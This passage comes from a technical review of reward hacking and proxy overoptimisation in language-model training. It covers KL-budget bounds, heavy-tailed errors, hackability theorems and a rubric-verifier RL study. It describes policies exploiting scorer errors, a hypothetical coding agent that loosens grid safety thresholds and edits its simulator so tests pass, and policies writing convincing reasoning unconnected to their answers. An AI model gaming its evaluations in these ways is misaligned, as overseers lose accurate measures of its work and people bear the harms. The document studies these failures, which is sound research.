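The derivation above gives the part with K. The other part depends on how many responses the data contains, which is at most 2M for M comparisons. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one outside the data gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the responses in the data are candidates for a new prompt. Let Z be the gain from the best of these candidates, or zero if all are below average. No policy can gain more than Z on average.

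The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e^(tE[Z]) is at most E[e^(tZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

which is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t finishes the proof. The table shows the result for p = 0.01.

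| Comparisons M | Largest useful divergence, ln(1 + 2pM) | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 nats | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ |

Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 14%. With 100,000 comparisons, divergence beyond 7.6 nats can't raise the ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the scorer's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the divergence budget K in step with ln(pM).

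To show that the bound has the right form, they construct a case that comes close to it. Pick a fixed set of about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. When a prompt arrives, the starting policy chooses at random among the candidates in the set. The optimised policy draws a random group of up to e^K of those candidates and takes the highest-ranked one. Picking one member of a group of size s instead of a random member costs at most ln s nats, so this stays within the budget. For large K and M the gain approaches

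σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))})

If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, each response's share of wins replaces the ranking. The upper bound stays the same, and the construction approaches the same gain as M grows.

The two bounds are within a factor of √2 of each other, as Aouad and colleagues describe them, when M is enormous but not at ordinary sizes. With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the set contains 447 responses, of which only four or five are candidates for a typical prompt. The best of these gains about 1σ, compared with a ceiling of 3.9σ. A better choice of pairs might close some of that gap.

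The mathematical model also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. Its proxy scores each response by its average gold reward given the labels. Under any policy that uses the labels, the average proxy score therefore equals the average gold reward, so raising one raises the other. More divergence eventually stops raising the gold reward, but it never lowers it. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong.

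The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated 600 responses to each with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and used the gold model to label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the largest gain in gold reward that best-of-n achieved at any n.

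For the smallest proxy without label noise, √(ln M) best described how this peak grows, explaining 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The pattern was similar for the larger proxies, for noisy labels (which changed about a third of the labels), and for a second method that reweights answers instead of picking the best one.

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker, because the two functions are almost linear transformations of each other over this range of M. The larger proxies without label noise fitted √(ln M) better, but with noisy labels the smallest proxy fitted ln M slightly better. Each fit also had two free constants, so the experiments test how the peak grows with data, not how high it is. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed, which suggests that the growth pattern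 doesn't depend on that assumption. The experiments didn't test the pattern with human preferences or with a policy trained against the proxy.

### Best-of-n with a correlated scorer

A scorer that is merely noisy wastes some of the optimisation without doing harm. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this for best-of-n when the gold reward G and the proxy score P have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

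G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is normal noise that is independent of the proxy scores. Best-of-n chooses an answer by looking only at the proxy scores, so Z still averages zero for the chosen answer. Its average gold reward is therefore ρ times its average proxy score:

E[G of the chosen answer] = ρ · E[highest of n proxy scores]

A perfect scorer has ρ = 1, so a scorer with correlation ρ always gets a fraction ρ of the ideal gain.

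| Samples n | Divergence used | Ceiling σ√(2K) | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 1.92σ | 1.77σ | 0.88σ |
| 256 | 4.5 nats | 3.02σ | 2.83σ | 1.41σ |
| 4,096 | 7.3 nats | 3.83σ | 3.63σ | 1.81σ |

Best-of-n with a perfect scorer gets within about 8% of the theoretical limit. A weaker scorer with ρ = 0.5 needs roughly 2,900 samples to match the perfect scorer's best of 16, but its gold reward rises with every extra sample.

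Gao and colleagues also concluded that ordinary noise could not fully explain the fall in gold reward they measured. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise, an answer's expected gold reward rises linearly with its proxy score. The slope is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), so with equal variances each extra proxy point raises expected gold reward by half a point.

Some proxy errors don't slow the rise in real quality during optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer's gold reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

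### What must go wrong among the highest scores

To find out what does cause a decline, sort the starting policy's answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average gold reward of answers at position u. The average gold reward after best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n u^(n−1) du

The factor n u^(n−1) is the probability density of the highest of n positions, and it concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. If r never decreases as u rises, f never decreases as n grows. So f can fall only if, over some range of scores, higher-scoring answers are worse on average.

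That range can be small. Suppose the gold reward equals u for the lower 99% of answers and zero for the top 1%, which contains answers that exploit the scorer. Then f(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1).

| Samples n | Average proxy position | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.08 |

The gold reward peaks at nine or ten samples, after 1.4 nats, and then collapses, even though the correlation between position and gold reward under the starting policy is 0.94. The normal scorer with a correlation of 0.5 is much less accurate on ordinary answers but never causes a decline. A developer who validated this example's scorer on 100 random answers would see about one from the faulty region and could easily dismiss it as noise.

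Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this kind of failure. For example, longer answers might always be better in the scorer's training data, so the scorer learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, where the rule no longer holds. They interpret the fitted constant β as a measure of such failures and α as reflecting ordinary noise, but they didn't check this interpretation separately.

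Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments also show how poorly correlation predicts the outcome. In one, a simple learned scorer chose among short programs built from six operations, with execution as the gold reward. The gold reward rose until about 512 samples and had fallen to 0.10 at 2,048, while selecting by execution reached 0.83. In a much larger space of programs, the gold reward levelled off without falling, but a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 got only 32% of the ideal gain at 4,096 samples, where the formula predicts 50%. Language-model judges had a correlation of only about 0.12 but got 74% of the ideal gain at 32 samples, because they ranked the best answers well.

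### When errors have heavy tails

Real quality can also fall without any region of especially bad answers, if the proxy reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability drops at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability drops more slowly. It shows that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the starting policy, even under a KL penalty.

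The derivation of the bound σ√(2K) requires the average of e^(tf) to be finite for some positive t. If the error f is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every positive t, so the inequality puts no limit on how much the average error can grow.

Suppose the scorer's error is independent of quality, is at least 1, and exceeds any L > 1 with probability 1/L³. An optimised policy could raise the share of answers with errors above L from 1/L³ to some larger ε without otherwise changing its behaviour. Its divergence from the original policy would be about ε ln(εL³) − ε.

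| Error size L | New share of such answers | Divergence used | Rise in average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 nats | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034 nats | 1,500 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0045 nats | 15,000 |

The proxy score rises sharply while the divergence shrinks towards zero, but the gold reward doesn't change because these answers are of average quality. Best-of-n still picks good answers at moderate n, but at very large n almost every answer it picks has a huge error, so the gold reward falls back towards its starting level.

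Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high gold reward. The result assumes that the errors are unrelated to quality and that the gold reward has no upper limit. In the example with the faulty top 1%, the gold reward still goes to zero, even though the errors never exceed 1 and so have the lightest possible tail.

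Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for the highest scores that existing reward models give, and the results were consistent with light tails. They caution that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice. A scorer that only gives marks between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but optimising against it can still lower the gold reward through other kinds of error.

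Even with light tails, a small KL divergence from the starting policy isn't necessarily safe. If 1 answer in 1,000 already exploits the scorer, raising that share to 1 in 10 takes only 0.37 nats, about as much as best-of-3 sampling. Wahi makes the general point that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit close to the starting policy, while a large change may go in a direction where the scorer remains accurate.

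### Does the gold reward turn only once?

If the gold reward rises to a peak and then only falls, a developer can look for the peak and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this stopping point the hacking threshold and offers a theorem to justify the search. The theorem covers best-of-n and related methods that select among a policy's answers without retraining it. It states that, once proxy scores are converted to positions between 0 and 1 as above, f(n) either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point for any bounded, non-negative gold reward.

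They name four possible shapes for the gold reward curve, depending on whether r(u) rises or falls at each end of the scale. If r(u) rises at both ends, the gold reward should improve steadily. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the gold reward should peak once and then fall. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the gold reward should dip once and then recover. If it falls at both ends, selection should only lower the gold reward.

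The theorem is too broad as stated. Take r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded, never negative and rises at both ends. Under best-of-n,

f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100)

The curve rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, then rises to 0.92 at n = 1,000, although the classification predicts steady improvement. The proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function over a changing distribution, but the function it averages also changes with n.

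A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. If r(u) changes direction at most once, then so does f(n), because the same result applied to r limits how often f can cross any given level. In the example with the faulty top 1%, r rises and then drops once, so f does have a single peak, at nine or ten samples. For a real reward model, a developer has to check whether r changes direction only once, since that depends on the model's errors.

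Khalaf and colleagues used the theorem to build an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the n where the slope of f is zero. They also applied it to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with a temperature setting how strongly it favours high scorers. In a test with 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, they reversed the proxy's ranking for the top 5% of answers. The tuned version beat plain best-of-n by 10% once n reached about 50. With proxies of 44 million parameters trained on a larger reward model's preferences, tuning also found the peak where there was one. Where the proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

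HedgeTune needs gold scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger but more expensive judge. The sample must include enough answers with the highest proxy scores. To estimate the effect of best-of-1,000, a developer needs gold scores for answers in roughly the top thousandth by proxy score, which are rare in a random sample.

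## Must a fixed proxy fail once the policy is capable enough?

Nobody has proved that every fixed proxy fails once a policy is capable enough. Several arguments come close to proving it, but each depends on premises that developers can sometimes change. Failure can mean that the policy does less well than it could have, or that it does worse than if nobody had optimised it. Some of the arguments establish only the first, milder kind.

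### Unhackable rewards hardly exist

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a gold reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy score while lowering the average gold reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still give the same average score to policies whose gold rewards differ, so it could in principle ignore some of the things people care about.

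Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, and the gold reward gives 1 point for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards are unhackable as long as the robot's policy is deterministic, meaning it always cleans the same set of rooms. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the gold reward.

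Even the two-room proxy can be hacked when policies can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 1.5 points of gold reward and 0.5 on the proxy. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 on both. Language models also choose their outputs at random, so the result for random policies is the relevant one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

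Skalse's later summary, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, sketches a proof, given here for answers to a single prompt. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some answer is best on both rewards and some answer is worst on both. A policy can mix the two, giving the best answer with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Any other answer has the same gold reward as this mixture at some p = α, and the same proxy score at some p = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than that answer on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable, a contradiction. Therefore α = β for every answer, and the proxy is the gold reward on a different scale.

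A pass/fail verifier that never makes a mistake doesn't meet this condition:

| Program | Gold reward | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0 | 0 |
| Works, but is insecure | 1 | 1 |
| Works and is secure | 3 | 1 |

A policy that always writes the insecure program has a gold reward of 1 and a score of 1. A policy that writes the secure program half the time and the broken one the other half of the time has a gold reward of 1.5 and a score of 0.5.

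Staying close to the starting policy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the policy starts with an equal mix of the three programs. Moving one percentage point of probability from each of the broken and secure programs to the insecure one raises the pass rate by a point and lowers the average gold reward by 0.01. Steps like this exist however small the permitted change is. Unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies, but Skalse doubts in a summary that this helps in practice, because the proxy in such a pair can be almost identical to the gold reward.

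The theorem concerns only whether a harmful step exists, not whether training will take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their definition conservative. If training makes both kinds of working program more common in equal proportion, the average gold reward in this example rises from 1.33 to 2.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for the more serious kind of failure. In their model a designer has a gold reward r* over outcomes, where an outcome is everything that happens after the agent starts work. The designer sends the agent a message of k bits, such as a set of human comparisons or a list of rules, and the agent builds a proxy reward r̂ from it. By the data-processing inequality,

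k ≥ I(r*; r̂)

The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. Marklund and colleagues call this a consequentialist objective.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average gold reward that a policy can get without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average gold reward from perfectly optimising a reward function that contains no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They have in mind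 cases where V̄ is near zero and V₀ is well above it. They assume this gap and support it with examples. Performance is catastrophic if the average gold reward falls below a threshold V† between the two values.

Their main theorem states that an objective that avoids catastrophe needs

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + s/2)

Here D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, and s is the standard deviation of the gold reward at the primordial baseline. Each outcome has an average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and the attainability p is the highest of these averages. The theorem also assumes that every outcome's gold reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, and that which outcomes the agent can reach is independent of what the designer wants.

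Marklund and colleagues work through a simple case that shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either good (1) or bad (0), and outcomes are divided at random into 1/p groups. Only one group is reachable, and the designer doesn't know which when writing the message. The proxy scores one outcome highest in each group, and the agent will bring about the top-scoring outcome in the reachable group. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is good and the top-scoring outcome must be good half the time, the proxy needs about 4 bits of information about that group. The groups are independent, so the designer needs 4 bits for each of them, including the unreachable ones. In this case the s/2 term drops out.

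| Share of outcomes that are good | Bits per group | 1 million groups | 1 billion groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 4 million bits | 4 billion bits |
| 1 in 1 million | 9 | 9 million bits | 9 billion bits |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 499 | 499 million bits | 499 billion bits |

Each comparison gives at most 1 bit, so even the smallest entry would take at least 4 million comparisons. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, roughly the plain text of a novel. The theorem shows that specifying a safe objective takes a prohibitive amount of information only if good outcomes are extremely rare or the number of groups is enormous.

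Marklund and colleagues think both hold. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. The proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator. A designer can patch any one of these failures, but there are too many to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a plan for every situation would need millions or billions of outcomes.

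That estimate mixes up two quantities. Writing down a particular outcome may take terabytes, but picking out a good one takes only log₂(1/share of good outcomes) bits. The two are close only if nearly every conceivable outcome is bad. That may be true, since most random outcomes are noise, but then a designer can rule out most of them with one short rule. The theorem assumes that every outcome's reward is independent of the others, which excludes such a rule.

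Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes form clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in a cluster. They argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. If some cluster is broad, such as "the grid keeps running and people can still change the software", a capable agent could almost always reach it. Then p is near 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The theorem would no longer rule out that the objective is safe, though this wouldn't prove that it is.

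### The right amount of capability

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove that a weak proxy can still be useful if the agent optimises it only a little. The agent starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away, with a parameter λ that sets how hard it optimises. For any number of bits, however small, there are a proxy and a positive λ that give an average gold reward above V₀. They call this Goldilocks' law.

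Their proof uses the proxy r̂ = ηr* + noise, where a small η means that the proxy contains little information. As λ starts to rise from zero, the average gold reward increases at a rate of η times the variance of the gold reward among the starting policies. If half of those policies have a gold reward of 0.4 and half 0.6, the variance is 0.01, so with η = 0.1 the average initially rises at a rate of 0.001 per unit of λ.

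So the theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues describe V₀ as useless but benign, so an outcome that beats it isn't necessarily valuable in the ordinary sense. The noise in their proxy is unrelated to real quality, whereas a scorer with a systematic bias could lower the gold reward from the first step. The theorem also doesn't identify which λ a developer should use.

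### Effort moves to what the evaluation covers

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* reaches a milder conclusion from weaker assumptions. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Its five axioms are:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
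- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The policy responds to the evaluation.
- The policy has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.
- With T tools, quality has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

The main proposition uses the first four assumptions and adds one about behaviour, that the policy acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the qualities, each with diminishing returns. An uncovered quality i has weight (1 − a)wᵢ, where wᵢ is its real importance and a, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score drives the policy. A covered quality has weight (1 − a)wᵢ + a·rᵢ, where rᵢ is its weight in the score. The proposition is that uncovered qualities get no more effort than in the ideal division, and that the total value falls short of the ideal.

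Suppose correctness and security matter equally, but the score covers only correctness. Both correctness weights are 1, and a = 0.5. The policy has 100 hours, and the quality of each part is the square root of the hours spent on it. Total quality is highest, at 14.1, when each part gets 50 hours. The policy instead spends 80 hours on correctness and 20 on security, for a total of 13.4.

With 400 hours, the policy spends 320 and 80, and the total rises to 26.8. In this model, a more capable policy always produces at least as much of every quality, so its real value never falls. The proposition therefore shows that a fixed proxy wastes some capability, but it doesn't show that the proxy fails once the policy is capable enough. The paper conjectures that, beyond some threshold, the policy will spend resources on making its outputs harder to evaluate, and the designer may then be worse off with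 a more capable policy. It gives a partial analysis and acknowledges that a proof is missing.

The fifth axiom concerns agents that use tools. The number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because pairs of tools interact. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities it can cover falls toward zero as tools are added. For example, if one pair in ten interacts and developers can run two checks per tool, they can cover at most 58% of the qualities with 50 tools, 34% with 100 and 4% with 1,000.

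The paper also claims that the loss grows as coverage shrinks, citing the main proposition. But the proposition doesn't compare different levels of coverage, and the claim can be false. The table extends the example to many equally important qualities, again with a = 0.5.

| Share of qualities covered | Value lost if each covered quality keeps the same weight | Value lost if the score's total weight stays the same |
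|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 4% | 2% | 62% |

In the middle column the score affects less and less of the work, so the policy mostly follows real quality and the loss eventually shrinks. In the last column the same pressure falls on fewer qualities, and the loss keeps growing. Training on a single number is probably closer to the last column, but this needs to be measured. A suitable experiment, which the paper proposes, is to give the same model more tools and measure the qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover.

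### What the Proxy Compression Hypothesis would have to predict

Wang and colleagues explain the same pattern without a theorem. According to their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, reward hacking has three causes. First, scorers give different behaviours the same score. Second, training pushes the policy towards whichever behaviours earn a high score most easily. Third, when developers update the scorer, the policy adapts to the update, and the two can end up with the same blind spots.

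Almost any case of reward hacking fits this account after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure compression before training and then predict where exploitation will appear. They could measure how often the scorer gives equal marks to outputs that a much stronger judge rates differently. This would be better than counting score levels, because a formal proof checker reports only pass or fail and is hard to fool, while a reward model with thousands of levels can be easy to exploit. If the hypothesis is right, policies should need less optimisation to exploit scorers that produce more of these ties.

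The compression explanation should also predict that, among outputs with equal scores, training moves the policy towards those that are worse and take less effort to produce. This would distinguish it from the other explanation, that scorers rank some bad outputs above good ones. If most of the lost quality came from these wrong rankings, compression wouldn't be the main cause. Gao and colleagues found that larger scorers are harder to overoptimise, which fits both explanations.

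### Which premises the theorems need

The three theoretical arguments share fewer premises than their similar conclusions suggest.

| Premise | Skalse and colleagues | Marklund and colleagues | *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is an exact maximiser | Not needed | Needed | Needed, for a blend of score and real quality |
| Nobody revises the proxy | Needed | Needed | Needed |
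| Outcomes are vast in number and few are good | Not needed | Needed for a large bound | Not needed |
| Rewards depend only on outcomes | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats unhackability as too strict, because only a proxy equivalent to the gold reward up to scaling can meet it. Under its looser definition, a proxy that correlates with the gold reward under a reference policy is hackable only if the proxy's best policy gets less gold reward than the reference policy. In the example of the three programs, always writing the insecure one is one of the verifier's best policies, and its gold reward of 1 is below the starting average of 1.33. But real training stops well before the highest possible score, and limited training that keeps the ratio between the two working programs never lowers the average gold reward below its starting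 value.

Limiting optimisation works only if the developer finds the right limit, and the gold reward can collapse after the policy has diverged only slightly. A divergence budget of K also caps the gain, at σ√(2K) if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The budget restricts how far the policy moves but not what it could already do at the start, so the same budget allows more good and more harm when the starting policy is more capable. It's also unclear how well the premise describes deployed models, whose parameters usually no longer change. Marklund and colleagues note that such models don't explicitly optimise anything but might behave as if they did, and leave this question open.

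Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually revising the proxy might avoid this failure. In their simple case, the designer needs 4 million bits to cover a million groups in advance, but would need only about 4 bits after learning which group is reachable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its theorem's conditions, the best policy for the repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy.

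The designer has to notice a bad outcome before it is irreversible. Raters who can't see a fault will miss it in every round, so revising the proxy doesn't add information that the feedback lacks. Wang and colleagues also report an experiment by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. Updating the scorer without outside feedback is riskier. URPO uses one model as both policy and scorer, and rewards that the model generated by itself often failed to produce a reliable scorer.

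Even if only a few of very many possible outcomes are good, human wishes have structure that helps to identify them. Someone who learns that a person dislikes one kind of blackout can infer a great deal about other blackouts. If the reward model starts from a language model, the text that taught it such regularities also counts towards the k bits in Marklund and colleagues' theorem. How much this helps depends on how the reward model generalises to outcomes unlike anything in its training data, which a capable policy is more likely to find.

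Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only rewards on outcomes. It doesn't apply if the designer rewards actions instead, for example by training the agent to imitate people. Some objectives of this kind require no information to be safe in the paper's sense, since an agent rewarded for copying a fixed uninformed policy gets about V₀. Other methods reward each step as it happens. Wang and colleagues cite MONA, which trains an agent to seek an overseer's approval for each step without optimising for later results. The overseer takes the long term into account.

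Scorers for steps are still proxies, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem also covers rewards on actions. Wang and colleagues describe scorers that rated longer reasoning steps higher when the logic was the same, and policies that learned to write convincing steps with no connection to their final answer. Approving actions also limits the agent to what the overseer can recognise as a good step. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. A designer who rewards only recognisably good steps gives up much of that advantage.

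## Does a stronger verifier stop exploitation?

In the experiments so far, a stronger verifier greatly reduces exploitation but doesn't end it, and it can't protect qualities that the scoring criteria leave out. The verifier's size is a poor guide to how much exploitation to expect. It matters more whether the verifier gives high marks to bad outputs that the policy can learn to produce.

### A weak and a strong verifier for the same policy

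The clearest comparison is in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues from Scale AI. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a verifier marked as met. In each subject, they trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

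A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. Before training, the team compared each verifier with the panel's majority verdict on answers to 1,000 prompts per subject.

| Verifier and subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
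| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The panel can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with human experts using macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the weak verifier 75 to 76, and the strong verifier 80. By this test, the strong verifier was as good as the panel members that judged it.

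### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the team ran the policy on 300 test prompts per subject. They called a criterion newly credited if the training verifier marked it as met at this checkpoint but not at the one before. They then defined

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If ten equally weighted criteria are newly credited and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

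| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. By the end, the panel judged that most of what the policy had just learned to get credit for was missing from its responses.

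The trend in this rate is easier to interpret than its level. The policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint, so a criterion can become newly credited by chance. Suppose the policy learns nothing and the strong verifier credits 30% of medical criteria at each checkpoint. It wrongly credits 4.8% of all criteria, so about 16% of its credits would be wrong, and so would roughly the same share of its new credits. The flat 15–21% under the strong verifier could therefore be mostly ordinary marking errors. Such errors can't explain most of the rise under the weak verifier, because only the policy changed.

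HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provided an outside check. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. The team could train each configuration only once, so these results don't show how much repeated runs would vary.

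### What the verifiers got wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence reason for each mistake, then grouped the reasons into three types:

- **Partial credit for compound criteria (36%).** The criterion asks for two things and the answer supplies one.
- **Implied content treated as stated (35%).** The verifier infers a claim that the answer never makes, or overlooks a missing reason or qualification.
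- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The verifier accepts a related concept, or any text on the right topic.

A verifier might credit an answer for the criterion "advises stopping the drug and calling a doctor" when the answer only advises calling a doctor. Such mistakes are elicitation errors, because the verifier has the whole answer and misjudges it.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. The team concludes that these mistakes reflect basic limits of rubric marking. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.4 described all the mistakes and was also one of the judges whose rejections defined them. In 33% of cases, the verifier missed one part of a two-part criterion. Splitting such criteria might help, but the study didn't test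 this.

### A warning sign that needs no outside judge

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers when it can't see the rubric:

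Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Δ is normally negative, and −Δ estimates a KL divergence per token. A value near zero means the policy already answers much the same without the rubric as with it.

In all four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifier, Δ peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, and then stalled or reversed. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising until the end of training or nearly so, so it gave no indication of when to stop.

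The signal works because the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. On medical prompts, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when shown the rubric, higher than it scored at any point in training without it. Stopping on time improved the panel's reward only slightly. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at Δ's peak gave a reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the weak verifier's peak.

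Δ measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect faults in the rubric itself. With the strong verifier, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though the policy's answers had become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the untrained one, and to rate both from 1 to 7. With the rubric, the models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

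| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

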